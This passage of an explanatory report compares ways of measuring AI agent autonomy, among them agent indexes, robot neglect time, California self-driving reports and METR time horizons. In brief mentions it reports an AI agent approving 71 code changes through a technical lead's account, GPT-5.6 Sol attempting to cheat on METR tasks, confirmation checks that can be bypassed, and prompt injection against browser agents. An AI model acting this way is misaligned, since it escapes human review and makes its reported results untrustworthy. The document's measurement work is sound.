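| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

The raters may have agreed about actions nearly as often as about orchestration. If every rater chooses the top level 80% of the time and the middle level 20% of the time, two raters will agree by chance in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so raw agreement of 78% gives a kappa of only about 0.30. For orchestration, where the ratings are more evenly spread across levels, chance agreement is 38%, and raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of about 0.67.

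*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* has a more extreme example, in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all their shared answers were "yes", and 0.77 after the researchers rebalanced the answers without changing the number of agreements. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, which concerns animal welfare inspections, reports the same problem with three raters and three categories.

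The actions rating still has a weakness, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, and a rater looking for AutoGen's settings may miss them. The individual raters' ratings may also have been spread more evenly across the levels than the consensus ratings, in which case their raw agreement about actions was below 78%. All of these figures are rough because they come from only ten applications.

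The human-in-the-loop rating, which is the closest to granted autonomy, was among the more reliable ratings. But raters can agree on a level even if the levels are in the wrong order. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval, which a three-level scale cannot record.

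### Autonomy or powerful tools?

The two impact attributes probably do not measure autonomy. Even if both ask permission at every step, an agent that can run any code can do more than one with three preset tools, and it will probably succeed at more tasks. Switching off code execution would therefore lower both the autonomy rating and the benchmark score, so the actions attribute fails the manipulation test. A container limits the damage an agent can do to its host machine, but it does not involve a person in the agent's work.

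One of the paper's lead authors has since separated autonomy from tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents, and puts tools under their own heading, "action space". Stein treats an agent's autonomy as depending on how someone has configured it, not on which tools it has. For example, a user can configure Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to complete many steps from one prompt, whereas voice assistants like Siri ask for input at most steps.

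Two of the ten AutoGen applications show why the separation matters. GPT-Academic got the top level for actions, environment and orchestration but the lowest for human in the loop, because it always consults the user. AutoTx never consults the user, but it has only preset tools and works inside a container. If we number the levels 1 to 3 and add up all five attributes, GPT-Academic gets 12 and AutoTx gets 11, so the totals don't show that only GPT-Academic consults the user.

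The same numbering allows a rough version of the discriminant test. Across the ten applications, the two impact attributes have a correlation of 0.83. Human in the loop, an oversight attribute, correlates less with the other oversight attributes (0.09 with orchestration and −0.37 with observability) than with the impact attributes (0.31 with actions and 0.37 with environment). A sample of ten can't establish much, but these scores don't support treating "oversight" as a single property, and it would be safer to report its parts separately. A full test would also need a capability score for each application, which Cihon and colleagues did not collect.

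### What a system does when idle

The AutoGen ratings describe agents that someone has already started. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, also tries to measure what a system does when nobody has asked it for anything. The scale has seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence (keeping memory and identity between sessions), environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. Its levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1 a system only responds to explicit triggers, at level 2 it follows rules or schedules, and at level 3 it adapts to its context. At level 4 it starts actions based on its internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals.

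Each dimension gets two scores, an active one for work that a user has started and an "ambient" one for idle periods. To reach level 4 on the ambient score, a system has to pass the idle-gap test. The rater imagines or arranges a period with no user prompt, scheduled trigger or event in the environment. If the system does nothing during that period, its ambient score can be at most 3, however impressive its work is at other times. Level 4 is therefore very close to self-initiation. An overnight report earns level 2 because a schedule started it, and a well-judged response to an incoming email earns level 3.

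Presgraves scored six systems and averaged the seven dimensions.

| System | Active average | Idle average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion system | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Hermes, Manus and Claude Code are all agents for carrying out tasks, and they score about the same when active. Hermes scores much higher when idle, but only because it does more scheduled work. According to Presgraves, all three would stop everything they do when idle if their triggers were removed. The idle average is a poor measure of self-initiation because schedules set by a person raise it.

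ChatGPT has the lowest active score, below Siri, although Presgraves describes its underlying model as highly capable. This suggests that the scale measures something other than capability. But some of the levels depend partly on capability. For example, a system needs an accurate model of its own current state to reach level 3 on self-awareness, and a better underlying model could provide that with no change in permissions.

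There are serious reasons to distrust the ranking. Presgraves was the only rater and also developed Airi, the top-scoring system. Presgraves scored Airi from about eleven months of direct interaction, but scored the other five systems from documentation, published prompts and known product behaviour as of May 2026. Presgraves discloses all of this, calls those five scores provisional, and adds that the dimensions were developed alongside the systems they were first meant to score.

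Airi's idle score also depends on whether the timer that periodically wakes it counts as a schedule. Presgraves counts a timer as a schedule if the rule behind it predicts the output, but not if the timer only provides computing time and the content comes from the system's internal state. This distinction is disputable, and a rater who rejects it would cap the affected ratings at level 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's level 4 idle ratings, its idle average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

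The distinction seems hard to apply consistently. Suppose a user sets Claude Code to start every hour, with an instruction to read its own notes and do whatever seems useful. The timer only starts the program, and nobody could predict the content from the rule. This arrangement might also pass by the reasoning that favours Airi, even though a user wrote the instruction and set the schedule. Presgraves does not report an experiment in which someone switched off the triggers and recorded what happened. That experiment would be worth doing, with independent observers and a written list of what counts as a trigger.

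### The AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition of the Index, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven annotators filled in 45 fields per product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second annotator checked each entry. They ran no experiments, and for open-source products they read the documentation instead of the code. They also invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responses they sought included substantive comments.

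Many products received a range of levels. Claude Code covers levels 1 to 4, because it behaves much like a chatbot in its planning mode but can take many steps without approval in its auto-approve mode. ChatGPT Agent covers levels 2 to 4, and Perplexity's Comet browser covers levels 4 and 5. Business platforms typically operate at levels 1 or 2 while a customer is designing an agent, and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

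Claude Code's range is good evidence that granted autonomy can vary within one product, depending on a setting the user controls. A regulator who knows only the product's name therefore knows very little about its autonomy. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. These ratings describe what the platforms allow, and customers may usually choose more cautious configurations.

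The selection of products also depended partly on capability. To enter the Index, a product needed at least level 2 autonomy, which Staufer and colleagues treated as equivalent to being able to do most tasks independently. That description comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and depends partly on competence. A product also had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions. These criteria are reasonable for finding important agents, but they exclude an incompetent agent with sweeping permissions, which would be the clearest example of autonomy without capability.

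Developers disclosed much less about safety than about features. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and the gaps were worst for safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Nine of the 30 products had published capability benchmarks, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents have "frontier" levels of autonomy, and only four of those have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so ratings based on documents partly measure how much a company publishes.

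The Index contains a little evidence for the prediction test, since it records security incidents and reported concerns for eight products. Staufer and colleagues say these problems are concentrated in browser agents, which have the highest autonomy levels. Their list includes two of the five browser agents (40%) and six of the other 25 products (24%). With one fewer browser agent on the list, the other products would have the higher rate. Browser agents also read strangers' web pages, which exposes them to hidden malicious instructions whatever their autonomy level.

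### What the settings leave out

A rating that uses only approval settings passes the manipulation test by construction, as the approval rule in the accounts office did. This helps anyone who wants to measure granted autonomy, but the rating would pass even if it predicted nothing about the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent allowed to continue for 100 rounds might get stuck after three.

A single setting can be misleading even about what an agent is permitted to do. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) inspected the code and documents of 157 open-source agent projects. They recorded access to tools as a capability and approval as a separate control on it. In 148 projects the model could cause commands to run, and 137 of those had some control in the category "approval and authorization", which includes access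 tokens that software checks automatically as well as human approval. In 123 projects, they also found a possible route around a check, where an action that needs confirmation in the interactive mode might be available without it in another mode. They present these as cases for review, not confirmed faults, but a rater who looked only at the confirmation prompt could rate an agent as more closely supervised than it is.

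Researchers who want to compare many projects also face missing data. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests sorting projects by the permissions in their coding agents' configuration files. But *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites Madatha's search of 10,008 code repositories, in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared any permission boundaries. For the rest, a rater would have to know the agent's defaults and any settings that users keep elsewhere.

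Practice can also depart from a rule that is clearly written and in force. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change before it entered the main code. Of 263 changes that went in under this rule, 71 were approved only by an AI agent using the technical lead's account. A rater who read only the settings would probably have recorded human review for all 263.

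## Field records from robots and self-driving cars

Permission settings show what a system may do without a person, but not how long it can operate without one. Robot engineers were trying to measure this by the early 2000s, and California later required companies testing self-driving cars to report some of this information every year.

### NIST's three axes

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops with government laboratories, the military and their contractors to agree on levels of autonomy for unmanned vehicles. After 17 workshops, the group generally thought a single number was too simple. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe three separate scores instead. They give the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which they would not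 call highly autonomous, because washing is a simple job and conditions inside the drum are predictable.

| Axis | What a rater would record | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human independence | Share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, share of the plan that people wrote in advance, operator's workload | Remote control | Almost no human interaction |
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and choices, collaboration, planning during the mission | A simple yes-or-no task | Several teams working together, planning in real time |
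| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that are correct, rate of change, how recognizable objects are | Static and simple | Few correct moves, rapid change, high risk |

Each axis runs from 0 to 10. A vehicle that takes up 66% to 95% of an operator's time is at about level 1 on the human independence axis, and one that takes up 6% to 35% is at about level 7.

To score a robot's environment, Huang and colleagues propose dividing the number of moves the robot could make by the number that are acceptable for its mission. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable, so the score is 1. If only two moves in ten are acceptable, the score is 5, and if none are, it is infinite. A narrow bridge may also score 1, although it is much harder to cross than a field. They therefore add a difficulty rating, based partly on how much wider the bridge is than the robot. But this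 makes the score depend on the robot as well as the environment, since a bridge that is easy for a small robot may be impassable for a large one.

Combining the scores into one level was even harder. Huang and colleagues give three sets of scores for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human independence: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each set adds up to 15. The second vehicle does simple missions almost alone, while the third does complicated missions in easy surroundings, so it is hard to see what a buyer would learn from a shared level of 15.

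An average can also hide a serious weakness. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out a complex mission however well it plans, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the two scores in such cases. The group also didn't settle the weights. In one worked example, a task scores 6 on a measure weighted 1 and 8 on a measure weighted 1.2, and they calculate (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average, which divides by the sum of the weights, would be 7.1.

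The axes also overlap. Some workshop participants thought a mission's complexity depends on how much a person helps, because people and machines break a job into different parts. Others thought a mission has the same requirements whoever performs it. The group also discussed whether an ant and a fully autonomous robot have the same level of autonomy. They might if human independence were the only measure, and only the other two axes would distinguish them.

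Those two axes come close to describing a vehicle's capability, since they cover the hardest missions and surroundings it can handle. ALFUS therefore comes close to the separation a regulator would want, but its measure of human independence still depends partly on competence. Huang and colleagues expect a vehicle to become more independent as it gets better at sensing, planning and deciding. The share of time in which an operator intervenes would also fall if the operator were absent.

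### Neglect time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They imagine a simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. A user gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time between the instruction and the stop.

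Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get the robot going again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the broader term "interaction effort", because working out what the robot should do usually takes more effort than pressing the buttons. The two quantities give an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once, called the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

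Suppose a robot runs for 9 minutes after each instruction and an instruction takes 1 minute. While it runs, the user can instruct nine others, so the fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. A robot that runs for longer does not always free more of the user's time. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that reasons for itself but accepts instructions only in formal logic. If it ran for 30 minutes and each instruction took 10 minutes to write, its neglect time would be more than three times the first robot's, but its fan-out would be only 4.

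The formula gives an upper limit. Interaction time rises as the team grows, because the user has to remember what each robot was doing. The job may also have too little work for all the robots the user could manage. For example, a third robot is no help if there are only two targets to reach.

Neglect time also depends on the task. Olsen and Goodrich point out that packing the obstacles more closely would change it, but making the field larger would not. If doubling the number of trees and rocks halved the neglect time to 4.5 minutes, the fan-out would fall from 10 to 5.5, even with the same robot, controls and user. A neglect time therefore describes a robot and a task together, and is incomplete when reported without the task.

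Another problem, which Olsen and Goodrich also recognize, is that a robot can appear more autonomous just by driving more slowly. At half the speed, the robot takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises to 18 minutes and its fan-out to 19. Measured by neglect time, the robot is now twice as autonomous, but the user gains nothing, because 19 slow robots cover exactly as much ground per hour as 10 fast ones if robots stand still while they receive instructions.

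Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time. A tester can put the robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it makes progress, which measures its self-sufficiency on that task. The tester can also watch real users and record the time from one instruction until the next, or until the robot gets stuck. Users who do not trust the robot will step in sooner, and some will notice that it is heading for a dead end before the robot detects it. This second measurement therefore also reflects how much freedom users are willing to give the robot, which is part of granted autonomy.

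Researchers can measure how much attention a robot leaves free by giving its user a second task. In an experiment that Olsen and Goodrich describe, Jacob Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot with one of two control schemes. With the more autonomous scheme they did many more problems and performed slightly better, though the experiment had very few participants. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues later treated a user's free time as the result of both the robot's autonomy and the design of its controls, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). A better joystick can therefore make a robot look more autonomous if a researcher counts only the minutes of human attention.

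### California's disengagement reports

In 2014, California began requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far each car drove in autonomous mode and how often it "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the definition. A disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car without a driver, it was a deactivation needed for safety.

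Journalists and campaigners usually summarized these reports as miles per disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) says Waymo improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. A news report, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, puts Waymo's figure for 2019 at 13,219 miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog highlighted that Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

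These figures are of little use for measuring granted autonomy, since a car with a safety driver has the same supervision whether the driver takes over once a year or once a mile. They are closer to a measure of self-sufficiency, but they are rather sensitive to small changes in the number of takeovers. Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 and reported one disengagement per 13,219 miles, or only about 110 in total. Thirty more takeovers by cautious drivers would have cut the average to about 10,400 miles. The definition of a disengagement also left companies to judge which takeovers were required for safety, and Robohub complained that different teams reported different things.

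The choice of roads can distort the comparison even more. The figures below are invented, and show miles per disengagement for two companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| On city streets | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| On motorways | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of miles driven in the city | 10% | 90% |
| Overall | About 6,900 | About 1,660 |

Company B's cars go 50% further between disengagements than Company A's on both kinds of road, but Company A's overall figure is four times as good because it tests mostly on motorways. Nuro's decline could also be due to worse software, harder streets or more cautious drivers, and we can't tell which from the two annual averages.

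The records also left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and commercial services running under a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). In 2019 most of Waymo's fleet was in the Phoenix area, so the records didn't cover it. The mix of testing changed too. Cars without a safety driver covered 12% of test miles in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and nearly half of them the following year, according to the State Assembly's figures.

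Companies themselves questioned the value of the reports, though Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardized measure available. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

The California DMV abolished the reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must instead report crashes, total miles, failures of the driving system and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions apply immediately and others will follow in stages.

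These events have more precise definitions. For example, hard braking counts if the car slows by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. A company cannot leave out a case because it thinks the driver was overcautious. But a busy street will still cause more hard braking than an empty one, so comparisons using the new figures will also need to account for driving conditions.

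### What the driving levels measure

The disengagement reports covered only systems at Level 3 or above on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and divides the work of driving between person and car. At Level 0 the person does all of it. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the person has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car also has to handle its own failures, for instance by stopping somewhere safe, but it still drives itself only within set limits, such as an area or type of weather. At Level 5 the car does all the driving without those limits.

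None of these definitions includes a success rate. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace can be Level 4 because its passengers don't have to take over. A car that crosses a continent with a single correction is probably more skilled, but it is Level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. The levels therefore assign responsibility without measuring skill, although a sensible manufacturer will not give a car a responsibility it cannot meet.

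A car that is responsible for handling its own failures may still handle them badly. In October 2021, according to the State Assembly, a rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV took away the company's permit and later reinstated it on the condition that a safety driver be present.

Regulators can also change a car's permissions without changing its software. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The decision was based partly on doubts about the company's honesty, which is separate from how well its cars drive.

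In ordinary cases, permission depends more closely on performance. Under the 2026 rules, a light vehicle needs 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can operate without one, and a heavy truck needs 500,000. Freedom and competence will therefore tend to rise together in road records, as they do when offices give their best agents the most freedom.

### Driverless cars that call for help

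A driverless car may still rely on people elsewhere. California's new rules distinguish a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a revised goal. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its remote staff are assistants. They respond to requests from the cars, which can reject their advice. About 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides each week.

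That is about 43 cars per assistant. This ratio isn't a true fan-out, because some cars are parked and some assistants may be waiting for a request. But 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so even if no assistant is ever idle, a ride takes less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average. This average excludes roadside staff, and we can't tell from it whether a typical ride involves ten short requests or none.

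US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their self-driving vehicles use remote assistance, a number that would settle this question. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, says that all seven refused to disclose it. Interiano (2026), answering for the self-driving truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. Waymo's letter to the senator said that requests per mile had fallen materially, but that the raw number was not material to understanding how well its system performs. The letter also said that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

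May Mobility argued in its letter that companies have no standard way of counting requests for assistance, so their rates are not comparable and could mislead. The argument is correct, though it also suits a company that wants to keep its number private. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres outside what the company has approved in advance, so some of its requests result from a permission rule. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and other requests are checks on whether a car is clean or empty. A single rate would combine requests caused by limits on permission, requests caused by limits on competence, and routine checks.

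The kind of help also differs. According to Tesla's letter, its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

Motional's letter is the most informative about what causes requests. In 2022, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions. After Motional improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid things, that share fell to about 6%. If other requests stayed equally common per mile, total requests per mile fell by almost nine-tenths. But these figures are shares, so they would be the same if obstacle requests had hardly changed and other requests had become far more common.

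Human help does not always improve the driving. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote human assistant. Counting that exchange only as a loss of autonomy would miss that the assistant caused the mistake.

California's new reports will not fill the gap. A car that stops in traffic counts as immobilized if it needs a remote driver, but not if it sets off again after a remote assistant's advice. A company could therefore reduce its immobilizations by giving more advice, which would make its cars look more independent even though people were helping them more often.

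### Comparing like with like

The same fleet's record can vary greatly from one day to the next because its surroundings change, even when the cars are just as capable. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. A rate that averaged that day with quiet ones would not describe either.

Robotics researchers deal with this by giving every robot the same course. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, cites NIST's search-and-rescue arena, where competition judges count the victims a team finds and subtract penalties. The arena makes the scores comparable, but they do not show whether the robot or its operator did the work. To find that out, a researcher would also have to count the operator's interventions, on the same course and with the same rule for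 when to step in. This is easier with software agents than with cars in traffic, because software agents can attempt an identical task many times. For cars, the nearest equivalent is to compare them on the same type of road in similar conditions, as the separate rows for city streets and motorways did for Companies A and B.

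## Agent benchmarks: task length and scores across many models

The best-known benchmark that runs many software agents on the same tasks, without human help, reports its results in hours. People often interpret those hours as the length of time an agent can work alone.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that runs this benchmark, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers define it as the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They wanted a unit that would outlast individual benchmarks, which models master ever more quickly, and that could put models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one scale.

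METR first times people on the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the current tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate.

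Before testing a new model, METR tries it on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each real task about six times, taking any number of steps within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, written for METR (2026). It can be rearranged as

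ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. The assumption is that the log odds fall linearly as the logarithm of t rises. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

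For each model, METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose the fit for some agent gives h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
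| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For this agent that is 240 minutes × 0.099, or about 24 minutes. An agent with the same h but a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of an hour. Two agents with the same h can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do short tasks.

If every task were a chain of equally difficult steps, as in the compounding-error formula, the 50% length would be only about three times the 80% length. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the ratio is around ten, probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% length is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and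 has mixed results on the rest. Whether an agent succeeds at a task near its 50% length therefore depends mostly on which task it gets.

### The latest estimates

METR's newest update, from 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

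Earlier estimates show how much uncertainty comes with such figures.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026, gives the figure for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the one for Mythos, and Tabbit (2026) lists the interval for Sol. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly redrawing its tasks at random and refitting the curve, so they mostly show how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Kwa reports having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours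 or 6.5.

Estimates of long horizons are the least certain. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time, Time Horizon 1.1. That suite, introduced in January (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but none takes more than 30 hours. A horizon near the top of this range depends on a few dozen tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

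Barry's analysis for METR shows how odd the effects can be. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. Barry changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which can only make its record better. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for failures on easy tasks, and a gentle slope also predicts a fair amount of success on very long ones. Without the easy failures the curve could be steeper, so it reached 50% sooner. (The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.)

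Barry also found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had published. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research and engineering tasks, at which this model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them.

The growth rate is more reliable than the estimates for single models, because an error that affects every model in the same way mostly cancels out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Changing the tasks can affect it more. When METR switched to the larger suite, the doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

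### What the hours measure

According to METR, the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go, while a person would write and revise. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might take two hours to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours, or it might fail within ten minutes.

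Nobody approves a command, answers a question or corrects a mistake during any run, whichever model is being tested. If one model has a horizon of 2 hours and another has a horizon of 12, the difference reflects their self-sufficiency, because it cannot come from how closely people supervised them.

METR's time horizon is also a capability score, because METR picks a scaffold to suit each model and repairs spurious failures. The test cannot measure autonomy separately from capability.

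METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, under an agreement that gave the company approval over the published text. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports. A third treatment gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (over five years of full-time work). The agent's behaviour and lack of supervision were the same in all three cases, so changing only the definition of a correct result changed the horizon by a factor of at least 24.

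The human completion times also affect the measured horizons. ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had hired slower programmers, every agent would have a longer measured horizon without behaving any differently.

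METR's definition of a single task also differs from what an owner might mean by leaving an agent alone. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once. A long task in its sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This definition is reasonable for measuring difficulty, but an agent working through the 1,000 problems could run for days without a person, and the work would still count as a one-hour task.

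An agent's horizon also varies by domain. The original tasks were all in software and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Kwa writes in a note for METR that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models' visual perception is poor. A model that completes two-hour programming tasks half the time might therefore reach that rate only on visual computer tasks of one to three minutes. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

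Task length may be the wrong measure in some fields. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success at it. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

Kwa also warns against using the horizon to decide what to delegate, because some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the invented agent with the four-hour horizon, the fitted curve gives a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds. This figure is unreliable because testing such high success rates requires far more tasks than METR has. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. Still, the gap between four hours and 22 seconds shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent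 can safely do unattended.

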